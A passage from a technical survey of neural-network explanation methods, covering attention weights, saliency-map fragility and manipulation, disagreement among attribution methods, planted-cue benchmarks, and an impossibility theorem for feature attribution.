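For the third test, they trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search because one set of learned parameters has to work for every text. They still succeeded to a considerable extent. One such network for film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's.

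In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful to a different model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation and gave it weights from several sources. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
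| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the weights from the network trained to differ were much worse guides than the original weights, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention contains real information about which words matter, which the alternative weights lack.

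This is good evidence that the original weights tend to fall on informative words, but weaker evidence that they show how the network reached its prediction. The film-review network with the uninformative weights classified reviews as well as the original did, yet its attention would have misled anyone who inspected it. Its hidden states contain information from neighbouring words, so it can put weight on "was" and still classify the review correctly, while the simple classifier receives only "was".

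"Explanation" also has different meanings in the two papers. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies which inputs were responsible for the output. They think such an explanation should be close to unique, or else the model should highlight all the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that a plausible account of a decision can be useful without being the only one, and that attention can provide such an account. They point out that Jain and Wallace did not ask people to judge the explanations, so the results cannot refute attention as an explanation of this kind.

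But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their alternative networks should concern anyone who wants one faithful account of the link between inputs and outputs. Somebody deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs a faithful account, so more of the original criticism applies to that decision than the title of the reply suggests.

### Why other weights work as well

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why these networks tolerate altered attention. Because the weights sum to one, the score before $\sigma$ is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce alone:

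$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the last layer. Suppose a review has three words whose hidden states score −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9. Any weighting whatever gives a score between −4.1 and −3.9.

Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in ordinary networks. Even the hidden states of neutral words often produced nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence, because the network had spread its prediction across all positions. A large weight on "was" then shows only that the network took its prediction from that position.

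They tried to fix this by penalising hidden states that drift too far from the representation of their own word. On film reviews, shuffling the attention weights now lowered the F1 score by 43.3 points instead of 13.4, while the score with unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Attention therefore has much more influence on the output in the modified networks.

It is less clear whether it is also faithful. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention to the words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is plausibility in the sense used here. If a classifier relies on "Posting", faithful attention would have to fall on that word. They also warn that their repair is not sufficient.

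In a preliminary experiment, adding layers made ordinary networks even less sensitive to shuffled attention. Shuffling the attention of a three-layer network for film reviews lowered its score by only 1.4 points. All of these networks are small and recurrent, so the results do not settle how informative attention is in transformers. But transformers mix information between words in many layers, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

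### Storing the same picture differently

An explanation can also change when the same data is encoded differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and made a second network for the shifted images. It was the same as the first, except that a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ now had bias $b - w \cdot m$, where $m$ is the shift. This cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should also be the same.

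Gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test, but gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a zero baseline, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

The same thing can happen to the two-word classifier. Suppose a program stores the count of "belief" minus 10. The classifier becomes

$$f = 0.5 \times (\text{stored value}) + 3 \times (\text{count of "Posting"}) - 1,$$

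and the message from before, with ten occurrences of "belief" and one of "Posting", still scores 2. Gradient times input used to give "belief" 5 and "Posting" 3. It now gives "belief" 0, so "Posting" ranks first. The SHAP values stay at 1 and 2.4, because SHAP subtracts the average, which has shifted by the same amount.

Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a picture instead of a single number. When the picture was a drawing of a cat, the cat appeared in the saliency map for a digit, and integrated gradients now failed with a black baseline too.

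This failure occurs largely because the baseline stayed uniform while the data moved. If one adds the cat to the baseline as well, $x - x'$ is what it was before, and integrated gradients returns the original map. The formula still works, but its user has to know what the stored numbers mean and which input the software treats as "nothing". A cat in a map of a digit is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody may notice a comparable error in a model for audio or text.

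### Changing the picture slightly

While the shift test encodes one picture in two ways, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the picture itself, but too little for a person to see. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel that altered the saliency map but not the predicted class. In one photograph, they moved the map's highlights from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of their three attribution methods to disturb, but it was still vulnerable.

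They also added or subtracted 8 at random for each pixel. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the maps did not change much. This result is more relevant for someone who isn't worried about an attacker. It suggests that individual pixels are unreliable but the general area of the highlights is fairly stable.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose what the new saliency map looks like. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely resembled that of a cat photograph. They repeated this kind of manipulation on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

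Their explanation involves the curvature of the decision function. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The gradient's direction is constant where the surface is flat, but where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change that direction a lot without changing the output.

A model with two features is enough to show this. Let $f = 3 \times \max(x_1, x_2)$.

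| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 3.03 | (3, 0) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 3.03 | (0, 3) |

The surface of constant output has a corner where $x_1 = x_2$, and crossing it moves all the credit from one feature to the other. Networks with ReLU units have many such corners, because each unit switches on or off somewhere. A photograph has many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in a unit's input. A linear model has no corners, so its gradient is the same for every input.

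For networks whose units bend smoothly, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the units bend. The paper therefore suggests computing the explanation on a copy of the network with smoother units. This brought manipulated maps back towards the originals, and the smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate, even when an attacker targeted them directly.

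### Whether the map or the network is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves defend the maps, arguing that both can be correct because the gradient measures the network's sensitivity at a different input after the picture changes. In the example with the maximum, the model responds only to $x_1$ at the first input and only to $x_2$ at the second, so the unstable map accurately describes an unstable network. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concludes that better explanation methods alone are not enough and that developers must also improve the models.

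This is a sound defence of the maps' faithfulness, but approving a classifier also means extrapolating to other inputs. If an invisible change to a photograph produces a different map, the first map is a poor guide even to a nearly identical photograph, let alone to the pictures the classifier will be used on.

Smoothing helps because it describes how the model behaves around an input rather than only at that input. In the example, replacing the corner with a gentle bend gives each feature a gradient of about 1.5 at both inputs. This gradient is less accurate for the exact input but better represents how the model treats similar inputs.

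It would be a mistake to pick whichever method is most stable, though. By that standard, an edge detector would do well.

### Disagreement between methods

Two attribution methods can also disagree on the same model and input. Jain and Wallace measured this by comparing attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

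For film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they ordered about 69% of the word pairs the same way. Between attention and deletion, it was about 0.30. For newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey, $\tau$ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13, little better than chance. In simpler networks that process each word separately before averaging, $\tau$ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8.

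Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the ranking of those words is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this noise may have lowered the correlations, but it should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was still higher by more than 0.2 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument against attention convincing.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, who found that popular explanation methods gave substantially different attributions for the same model and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflict. Faithfulness scores may not resolve it either, since they can also conflict.

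Two methods may explain the same prediction differently because they measure different things, so this is worth checking first. For $f = 3 \times \max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1.01, 1.00), the gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. If a missing feature counts as zero, the SHAP values are 1.53 and 1.50, because $x_2$ alone would have produced almost the same output. The gradient is better for finding the effect of a tiny change, and SHAP is better for finding which features could have produced the prediction.

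Taking a vote among explanation methods has limited value because the majority may share the same weakness, as in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments.

### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Thackshanaramana's own experiments kept the method fixed and varied the model. On each of 24 tabular datasets, such as loan applications and medical measurements, Thackshanaramana trained four ensembles of decision trees and one linear model, logistic regression. Training each of these five classifiers with three random seeds produced 360 models.

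The comparison used only the test records that all five models put in the same class, on average 68.3% of all test records. Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values for each model on these records and correlated the feature rankings of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

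The disagreements often involved the most important features. In one study, logistic regression and the tree-based model XGBoost made the same income predictions for all 200 people from a census dataset. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for reliance on sex would probably flag only logistic regression.

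The reason lies mostly in interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Take two invented models for approving job applicants, who may have a degree, experience, both or neither. Each fact is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. The first model's score is 1 for applicants with both and 0 for everyone else. The second is linear, with a score of $0.5 \times \text{degree} + 0.5 \times \text{experience} - 0.25$. Both approve scores above 0.5, and they make the same decision about every possible applicant. For someone with a degree but no experience, the SHAP values are:

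| Model | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Linear | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The missing experience outweighs the degree three to one in the first model, while the two balance in the second. Both explanations are exact, because SHAP explains the scores, and the models compute different scores before reaching the same decision.

This makes it hard to dispute Thackshanaramana's basic claim that identical predictions can have different explanations. The stronger claim, that the model class determines the explanation, has weaker support.

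Thackshanaramana calls the models equivalent when they predict the same class for a record, even if their scores differ. The models' average accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. The study computed SHAP values with one algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, so part of the gap between them may come from the algorithms. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap in average correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximation but acknowledges that the effect may be partly specific to SHAP.

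The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their explanations correlated at exactly 1.000, with no variation, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at 0.369. The perfect correlation suggests that the seeds made no difference and each pair was the same model twice. This is likely because the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling. If so, the control does not show how much explanations vary within a model class.

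The results for neural networks don't fit the stronger claim very well either. Explanations from two networks correlated at 0.55 on average, barely more than those from a network and a tree-based model, at 0.51. Thackshanaramana suspects that random variation in training caused this, but did not test it. The main study covers only tabular data with two classes, and Thackshanaramana leaves open whether the findings extend to language models.

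Explanations can depend on other choices besides the model. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that they may vary with how a classifier measures distances between data points, even when performance is similar, and recommends that developers report the distance measure they use.

Thackshanaramana proposes scoring the reliability of each prediction by the average correlation between the explanations of several models that agree on it. When the score is below 0.5, Thackshanaramana advises against treating any single model's explanation as definitive. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data, such as which factors really go with a high income, but less suitable for deciding whether to trust a particular classifier.

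Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two horse classifiers, and only one of the two saliency maps highlighted the photographer's tag. That difference was the most useful thing about the maps, but a low reliability score would have been a reason to discount both. If two models work differently, faithful explanations should differ, and this difference makes it possible to choose between models with the same accuracy.

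Because models that make the same predictions can have different explanations, an auditor cannot check a supplier's explanations by training another model that makes the same predictions. Tutek and Šnajder note, citing earlier work, that developers can even build a biased model whose explanations show no sign of bias. A supplier's explanations are therefore weak evidence for an auditor.

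## Planting a cue to see whether explanations reveal reliance on it

To test whether explanations differ when models work differently, one needs two models and certain knowledge of how they differ. Real classifiers rarely offer that, but experimenters can create it by planting a cue, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their artificial features in book and DVD reviews. The full experiment has four steps:

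1. Add a cue to the data, such as a watermark, so that it goes with one of the classes.
2. Train some models on these data, and others on data in which the cue is absent or uninformative.
3. Confirm from the models' behaviour which of them rely on the cue.
4. Compute attributions for both kinds of model on the same inputs, and see whether the attributions tell the models apart.

Some experiments explain only models that rely on the cue and check that the attributions highlight it. A method that highlighted watermarks in every model would do very well in such an experiment, but it would not help anyone tell whether a particular model relies on them.

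### Forcing a model to use the cue

Adding a cue to the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier benchmark that placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that also revealed the class. A network trained on it could classify the pictures from the animal alone or from the background alone, so it was unclear which a correct attribution should highlight.

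High accuracy shows that a model relies on a planted cue only if the model could not do as well without it. To ensure this, researchers can scramble the labels before adding the cue. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the cue cannot expect to be right more often than $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, it can only guess. They then add the cue according to the new labels, such as by putting a watermark on every picture now labelled 1. If a model then gets 95% of 200 test pictures right, it must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing that well is negligible.

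Zhou and colleagues planted a cue in photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. The cue was a watermark, a blur, a change in brightness or hue, or added noise. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell within the area that the cue could alter. Nearly all of it should have, since nothing else in the pictures was related to the labels. None of the five methods they tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% that a random map would have placed there.

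This standard is hard to meet when the cue is small. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, it receives only about 34% of the total score, yet any viewer would notice it. So a person can notice a cue even when its share is low.

Two other results are harder to excuse. The pictures labelled 0 had no watermark, and the networks could recognise them by its absence, but the attributions often marked the empty spot less clearly than they marked the watermark itself. Someone who inspected only those pictures could easily conclude that the network was relying on the birds. And SHAP, the only method that responded consistently to the watermark's visibility, worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on the faint ones, where people need the most help.

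Zhou and colleagues also planted a cue in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. Recurrent networks with attention classified these reviews with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 10.3% of the attention on average. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that such networks spread their prediction across many positions.

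Models that select a rationale did much better. In these models, one component picks some words and another classifies the review from those words alone. When all the articles indicated the label, the rationales were almost perfect in nearly every case. But when the articles in one half of a review indicated the label and those in the other half were decoys, the rationales included decoys and missed some of the informative articles. The classifier can use only the words in the rationale, but it doesn't have to use all of them.

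Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the chosen explanation method highlights it. This is good advice, though the test should also include models that do not use the feature.

### Cues that interact

A model may use a cue only in combination with something else. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark for testing such cases. Its pictures are black squares, 64 by 64 pixels, that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box in random positions. The researchers label the pictures by a rule they choose and train a network on them. They then compare pictures that differ in one object to confirm that the network follows the rule.

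When the rule involved one object, most methods placed more than half of their attribution on that object on average. The exceptions were gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. One version of DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, succeeded for every combination of objects. When the rule involved several objects, the methods succeeded much less often, and many put more attribution on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule. The methods performed worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, and every method had clear failures even with one-object rules.

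Some of these failures may come from what the benchmark expects of an attribution rather than from the attribution method. Under one of the rules, if the small box is present, the class is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the class is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. A picture with both boxes and a B therefore belongs to class 1. According to the benchmark, an attribution for this picture should not highlight the letter, because changing the letter would not change the class.

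One can work out the SHAP values by hand, if the model's score is 1 or 0 and a picture with neither a letter nor the small box scores 0. Starting from a blank picture, add the three objects in each of the six possible orders and record how the score changes:

| Object | SHAP value | Effect of removing it from the full picture |
|---|---|---|
| Letter B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large box | 0.5 | −1 |
| Small box | 0 | 0 |

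SHAP gives the letter half the credit because the letter raises the score whenever it is added before the small box. These values are correct, but readers would be wrong to conclude from them that this prediction depends on the letter. The benchmark therefore measures only whether attributions show what a prediction depends on, which is reasonable because users often want to know this.

### Tags on chest X-rays

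SHAP did well in an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. As the cue, they planted a hospital tag in one corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area along the bottom of the image. They varied the share of positive training images with the cue from none to all.

The explanations were scored only on images where adding the cue reversed the prediction, so the cue certainly mattered. One score was the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. Another compared the explanations of the same image with and without the cue, which ought to differ if the prediction does. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations, came closest to the ideal. SHAP was extremely good at finding the cue when it was a tag but did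 poorly when it was vertical lines. Guided backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the training data had contained it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on a spurious cue. This is encouraging for large cues that decide a prediction by themselves. But a person inspecting a real classifier doesn't know which predictions a cue decides, and will mostly see images where it makes less difference.

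The baseline also has a problem. Sun and colleagues expect a good explanation to ignore the cue if no training image contained it, but they include only images whose prediction the cue reverses. If adding a tag reverses the prediction of a classifier trained without tags, the tag has affected the output, and a faithful explanation should highlight it. A feature can affect a model's output even if the model hasn't learned it as a shortcut, and the next experiment depends heavily on this distinction.

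### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats have it, so it carries no information about the class. The third version has no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random starting points for each of five divisions of the data.

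They tested every network on held-out pictures from all three versions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
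| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then took 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark, and computed attributions for all the networks. They used integrated gradients, deconvolution, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. The settings for LRP were those that had revealed the photographer's tag in 2019. For each map they divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a value of 1 means no special emphasis. These are the average values for cat pictures, for two of the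 methods:

| Training data | Integrated Gradients, watermark present | Integrated Gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

The maps emphasised the watermark whenever it was present, regardless of what the network had learned. The emphasis was strongest in the networks trained without watermarks, which cannot have learned a shortcut involving them. Someone who used the strength of this emphasis to identify models with a shortcut would therefore choose the wrong ones. Even an edge filter gave the watermark a value of 1.79 on the same pictures.

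Clark and colleagues summarised this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in emphasis that a single factor accounts for. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the training data had been confounded or balanced accounted for only 2% to 3%. They conclude that the attributions mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test picture, and very little of what the model has learned about it.

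The 3% figure makes the attributions look slightly worse than they are. It pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark's large effect adds variation, which lowers the share explained by training. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. A person who knew the typical values for both kinds of network could then guess correctly from one map which kind produced it about two-thirds of the time, but someone with a single classifier would not have those values for comparison.

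The maps again barely showed the watermark's absence, even though a picture without one was probably a cat in the confounded data. The watermark always appeared in the same place, but when it was missing, the maps gave that place little or no special emphasis.

### Brightness and the meaning of zero

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the overall lightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, an even clearer sign that they relied on lightness. But for four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to lightness rose with the lightness of the test picture in all three kinds of network.

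Deconvolution was the exception. It gave more attribution to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness, which is what a method should do. This result is surprising because deconvolution did poorly in SMERF. It also did not do well with the watermarks.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark study with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the lightest colours and 1 for the darkest, but the pictures were the same. The networks performed about as well as before. This time, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark's area less emphasis when the watermark was present, and integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Edges cannot explain the reversal, because inverting the values does not move them.

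The baseline probably explains much of this result. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives bright pixels large multipliers under the usual encoding and small ones under the inverted encoding, much as in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment with shifted digits. This part of the result is a reason to choose the baseline carefully, and it may not apply to methods without one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ emphasised the watermark under both encodings.

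### Why a faithful map might highlight the watermark

Clark and colleagues show convincingly that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a learned shortcut. Their further claim, that attributions are largely independent of the model, does not quite follow.

First, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution. A network with the shortcut should use the watermark as evidence for "dog", so the watermark's pixels should on balance count towards that class. In a balanced network, positive and negative scores might largely cancel. Suppose four watermark pixels score +2, +2, +2 and +2 in one network and +2, −2, +2 and −2 in another. The absolute values total 8 in both networks, but the signed totals are 8 and 0. Taking absolute values also made integrated gradients look worse in the randomization tests. Clark and colleagues wanted to measure importance for either class,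 which is also what many users look at, but the study leaves open whether signed maps would separate the networks better.

Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.85 when most of the dogs did. The watermark therefore affected their output, and the further drop in the last case suggests that it shifted the networks' predictions for dogs towards cat. A map that highlights the watermark may faithfully show this effect, even though the network never learned anything about watermarks.

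The balanced networks could also have a legitimate use for the watermark. It brightens whatever lies beneath it, so a network might use the watermark's pixels to subtract their effect and recover the dog's ear underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It contains no information about the class but helps to clean up features that do, like $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the three-feature model discussed with the deletion tests. As Clark and colleagues point out, "correcting" a network that uses the watermark this way would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate.

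A bright watermark on a saliency map could indicate a shortcut, a harmless correction, a disturbance by something unfamiliar, or just a conspicuous pattern in the picture. Determining how much of the emphasis is faithful would require comparing each map with how much the watermark changed that network's output on that picture, but Clark and colleagues report only the overall AUROC. The ambiguity is a problem for deciding whether to deploy the classifier, because even a perfectly faithful map of one prediction would not allow us to tell which of these possibilities was right.

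These results come from one simple type of network and the default settings of each method, so they may not carry over to other designs. But the warning about conspicuous features probably applies widely. Brain lesions often stand out in a scan, so an attribution method may highlight them even if the network doesn't use them, and the result could be mistaken for evidence that it does. Clark and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background.

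### Cues that appear only at test time

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, planted cues only in the test data. In one experiment, a network learned to tell circles from squares, and they then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test picture with a square. In another, a language model learned to recognise sentences containing "apple" or "banana", and they inserted words such as "peach" into most of those sentences in the test data. They reason that a model trained without the cue cannot depend on it, so its explanations should not change when the cue is added. If the explanations do change, the explanation method is justifying the output after the fact, which they call explanatory inversion.

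Adding the cue raised inversion, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, in every case. The increase was 14 to 18 points for tabular data and 8 to 17 for pictures. For text it was 10 points for SHAP and 6 for integrated gradients, but only 0.4 for LIME. A proposed fix, which shrinks attributions that fluctuate when the input changes slightly, reduced the increase by only 1.8 points on average.

The experiment assumes that an unfamiliar cue doesn't affect the predictions, but the watermark results give good reason to doubt that. If "peach" changes the model's output because it resembles "apple", an explanation should give "peach" some weight.

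The inversion score also has a problem, because part of it penalises a close match between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output. In the two-word classifier, the output and the deleted word's gradient times input both fall by 3 when "Posting" is deleted, and by 5 when every "belief" is deleted. The match is perfect because the attribution is exactly right, yet this part of the score would penalise it as heavily as possible. The rise in the scores is therefore weak evidence that the methods are at fault.

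### An impossibility theorem

Planted-cue experiments can show that an explanation method fails on particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They consider how the model's output would change if one feature of an input $x$ changed by up to some amount $\delta$.

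The theorem applies to attributions with two properties. The first is completeness, here extended to baselines that consist of many inputs:

$$\sum_j a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. For integrated gradients the baseline is usually a single input, and for SHAP it is usually the training data. The attributions must also be linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the attribution of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$ and on that feature's values.

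The setting must also meet two conditions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way within that range and follow a line with a bend outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units easily satisfy this second condition.

A model $f$ with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline $0$. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the values $f$ takes between $0$ and $1$.

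| Model's output as the feature goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at the halfway point, then rises to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |

A feature can have an attribution of 0 whether the model ignores small changes to it or responds strongly to them. It can have an attribution of 1 whether such changes would leave the model's output the same, raise it or lower it. Changing the function far from the input can always produce the desired attribution without affecting the function's behaviour nearby. With many features, the same construction works for a model that uses only one of them, because linearity allows that feature to be treated separately.

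Now suppose that somebody uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "insensitive to this feature" and "sensitive to it". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all insensitive models, and the sensitivity the lowest over all sensitive ones. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule that looks only at the attribution can guarantee a better result.

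The theorem describes the worst case and does not imply that SHAP is useless for every trained network. If the model is linear, SHAP and integrated gradients answer the question correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply if the change reaches the baseline. In the one-feature example, the attribution is exactly the effect of setting the feature to 0. This may help explain why SHAP found the hospital tags so well, since hiding the tag is close to the comparison SHAP makes. When features interact, attributions can be wrong even for changes that reach the baseline, as the letter B showed.

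Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted which features the output was sensitive to and which way it would move. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less discouraging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, and a person looking for a watermark cares about the effect of changing hundreds of pixels together.

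The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. The gradient is the last column of the table above, so it is correct by definition for small enough changes. It can still mislead about larger changes, as in the third row.

### Querying the model directly

The theorem limits what one can infer from an attribution, but anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see whether the output changes. This works because it tests the model on the inputs in question, so the model's behaviour on other inputs cannot affect the result.

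Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many such queries a guarantee requires. Suppose that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and one wants to detect whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen changes to one feature, the probability of detecting this is at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

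and the test never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a probability of over 90%. Searching all the pixels of a photograph would be infeasible. Knowing which feature to suspect is the difficult part, but a person who already suspects a particular watermark can skip the search and test for it directly by pasting it onto some pictures and erasing it from others.

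## Whether people find flaws they were not told about

Explanations would be most useful to someone who doesn't yet suspect a particular cue. In most experiments so far, though, researchers already knew the cue and checked whether attributions highlighted it, which shows only that an explanation can confirm a suspicion.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To discover this from saliency maps, she must inspect an X-ray that has the tag, or notice something odd in the map of one that doesn't. She must also compute the map for the class that the tag goes with, and then realise that a highlighted tag is a problem. If she already suspected the tag, she could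 choose the right image and class straight away.

### Networks with a verified flaw

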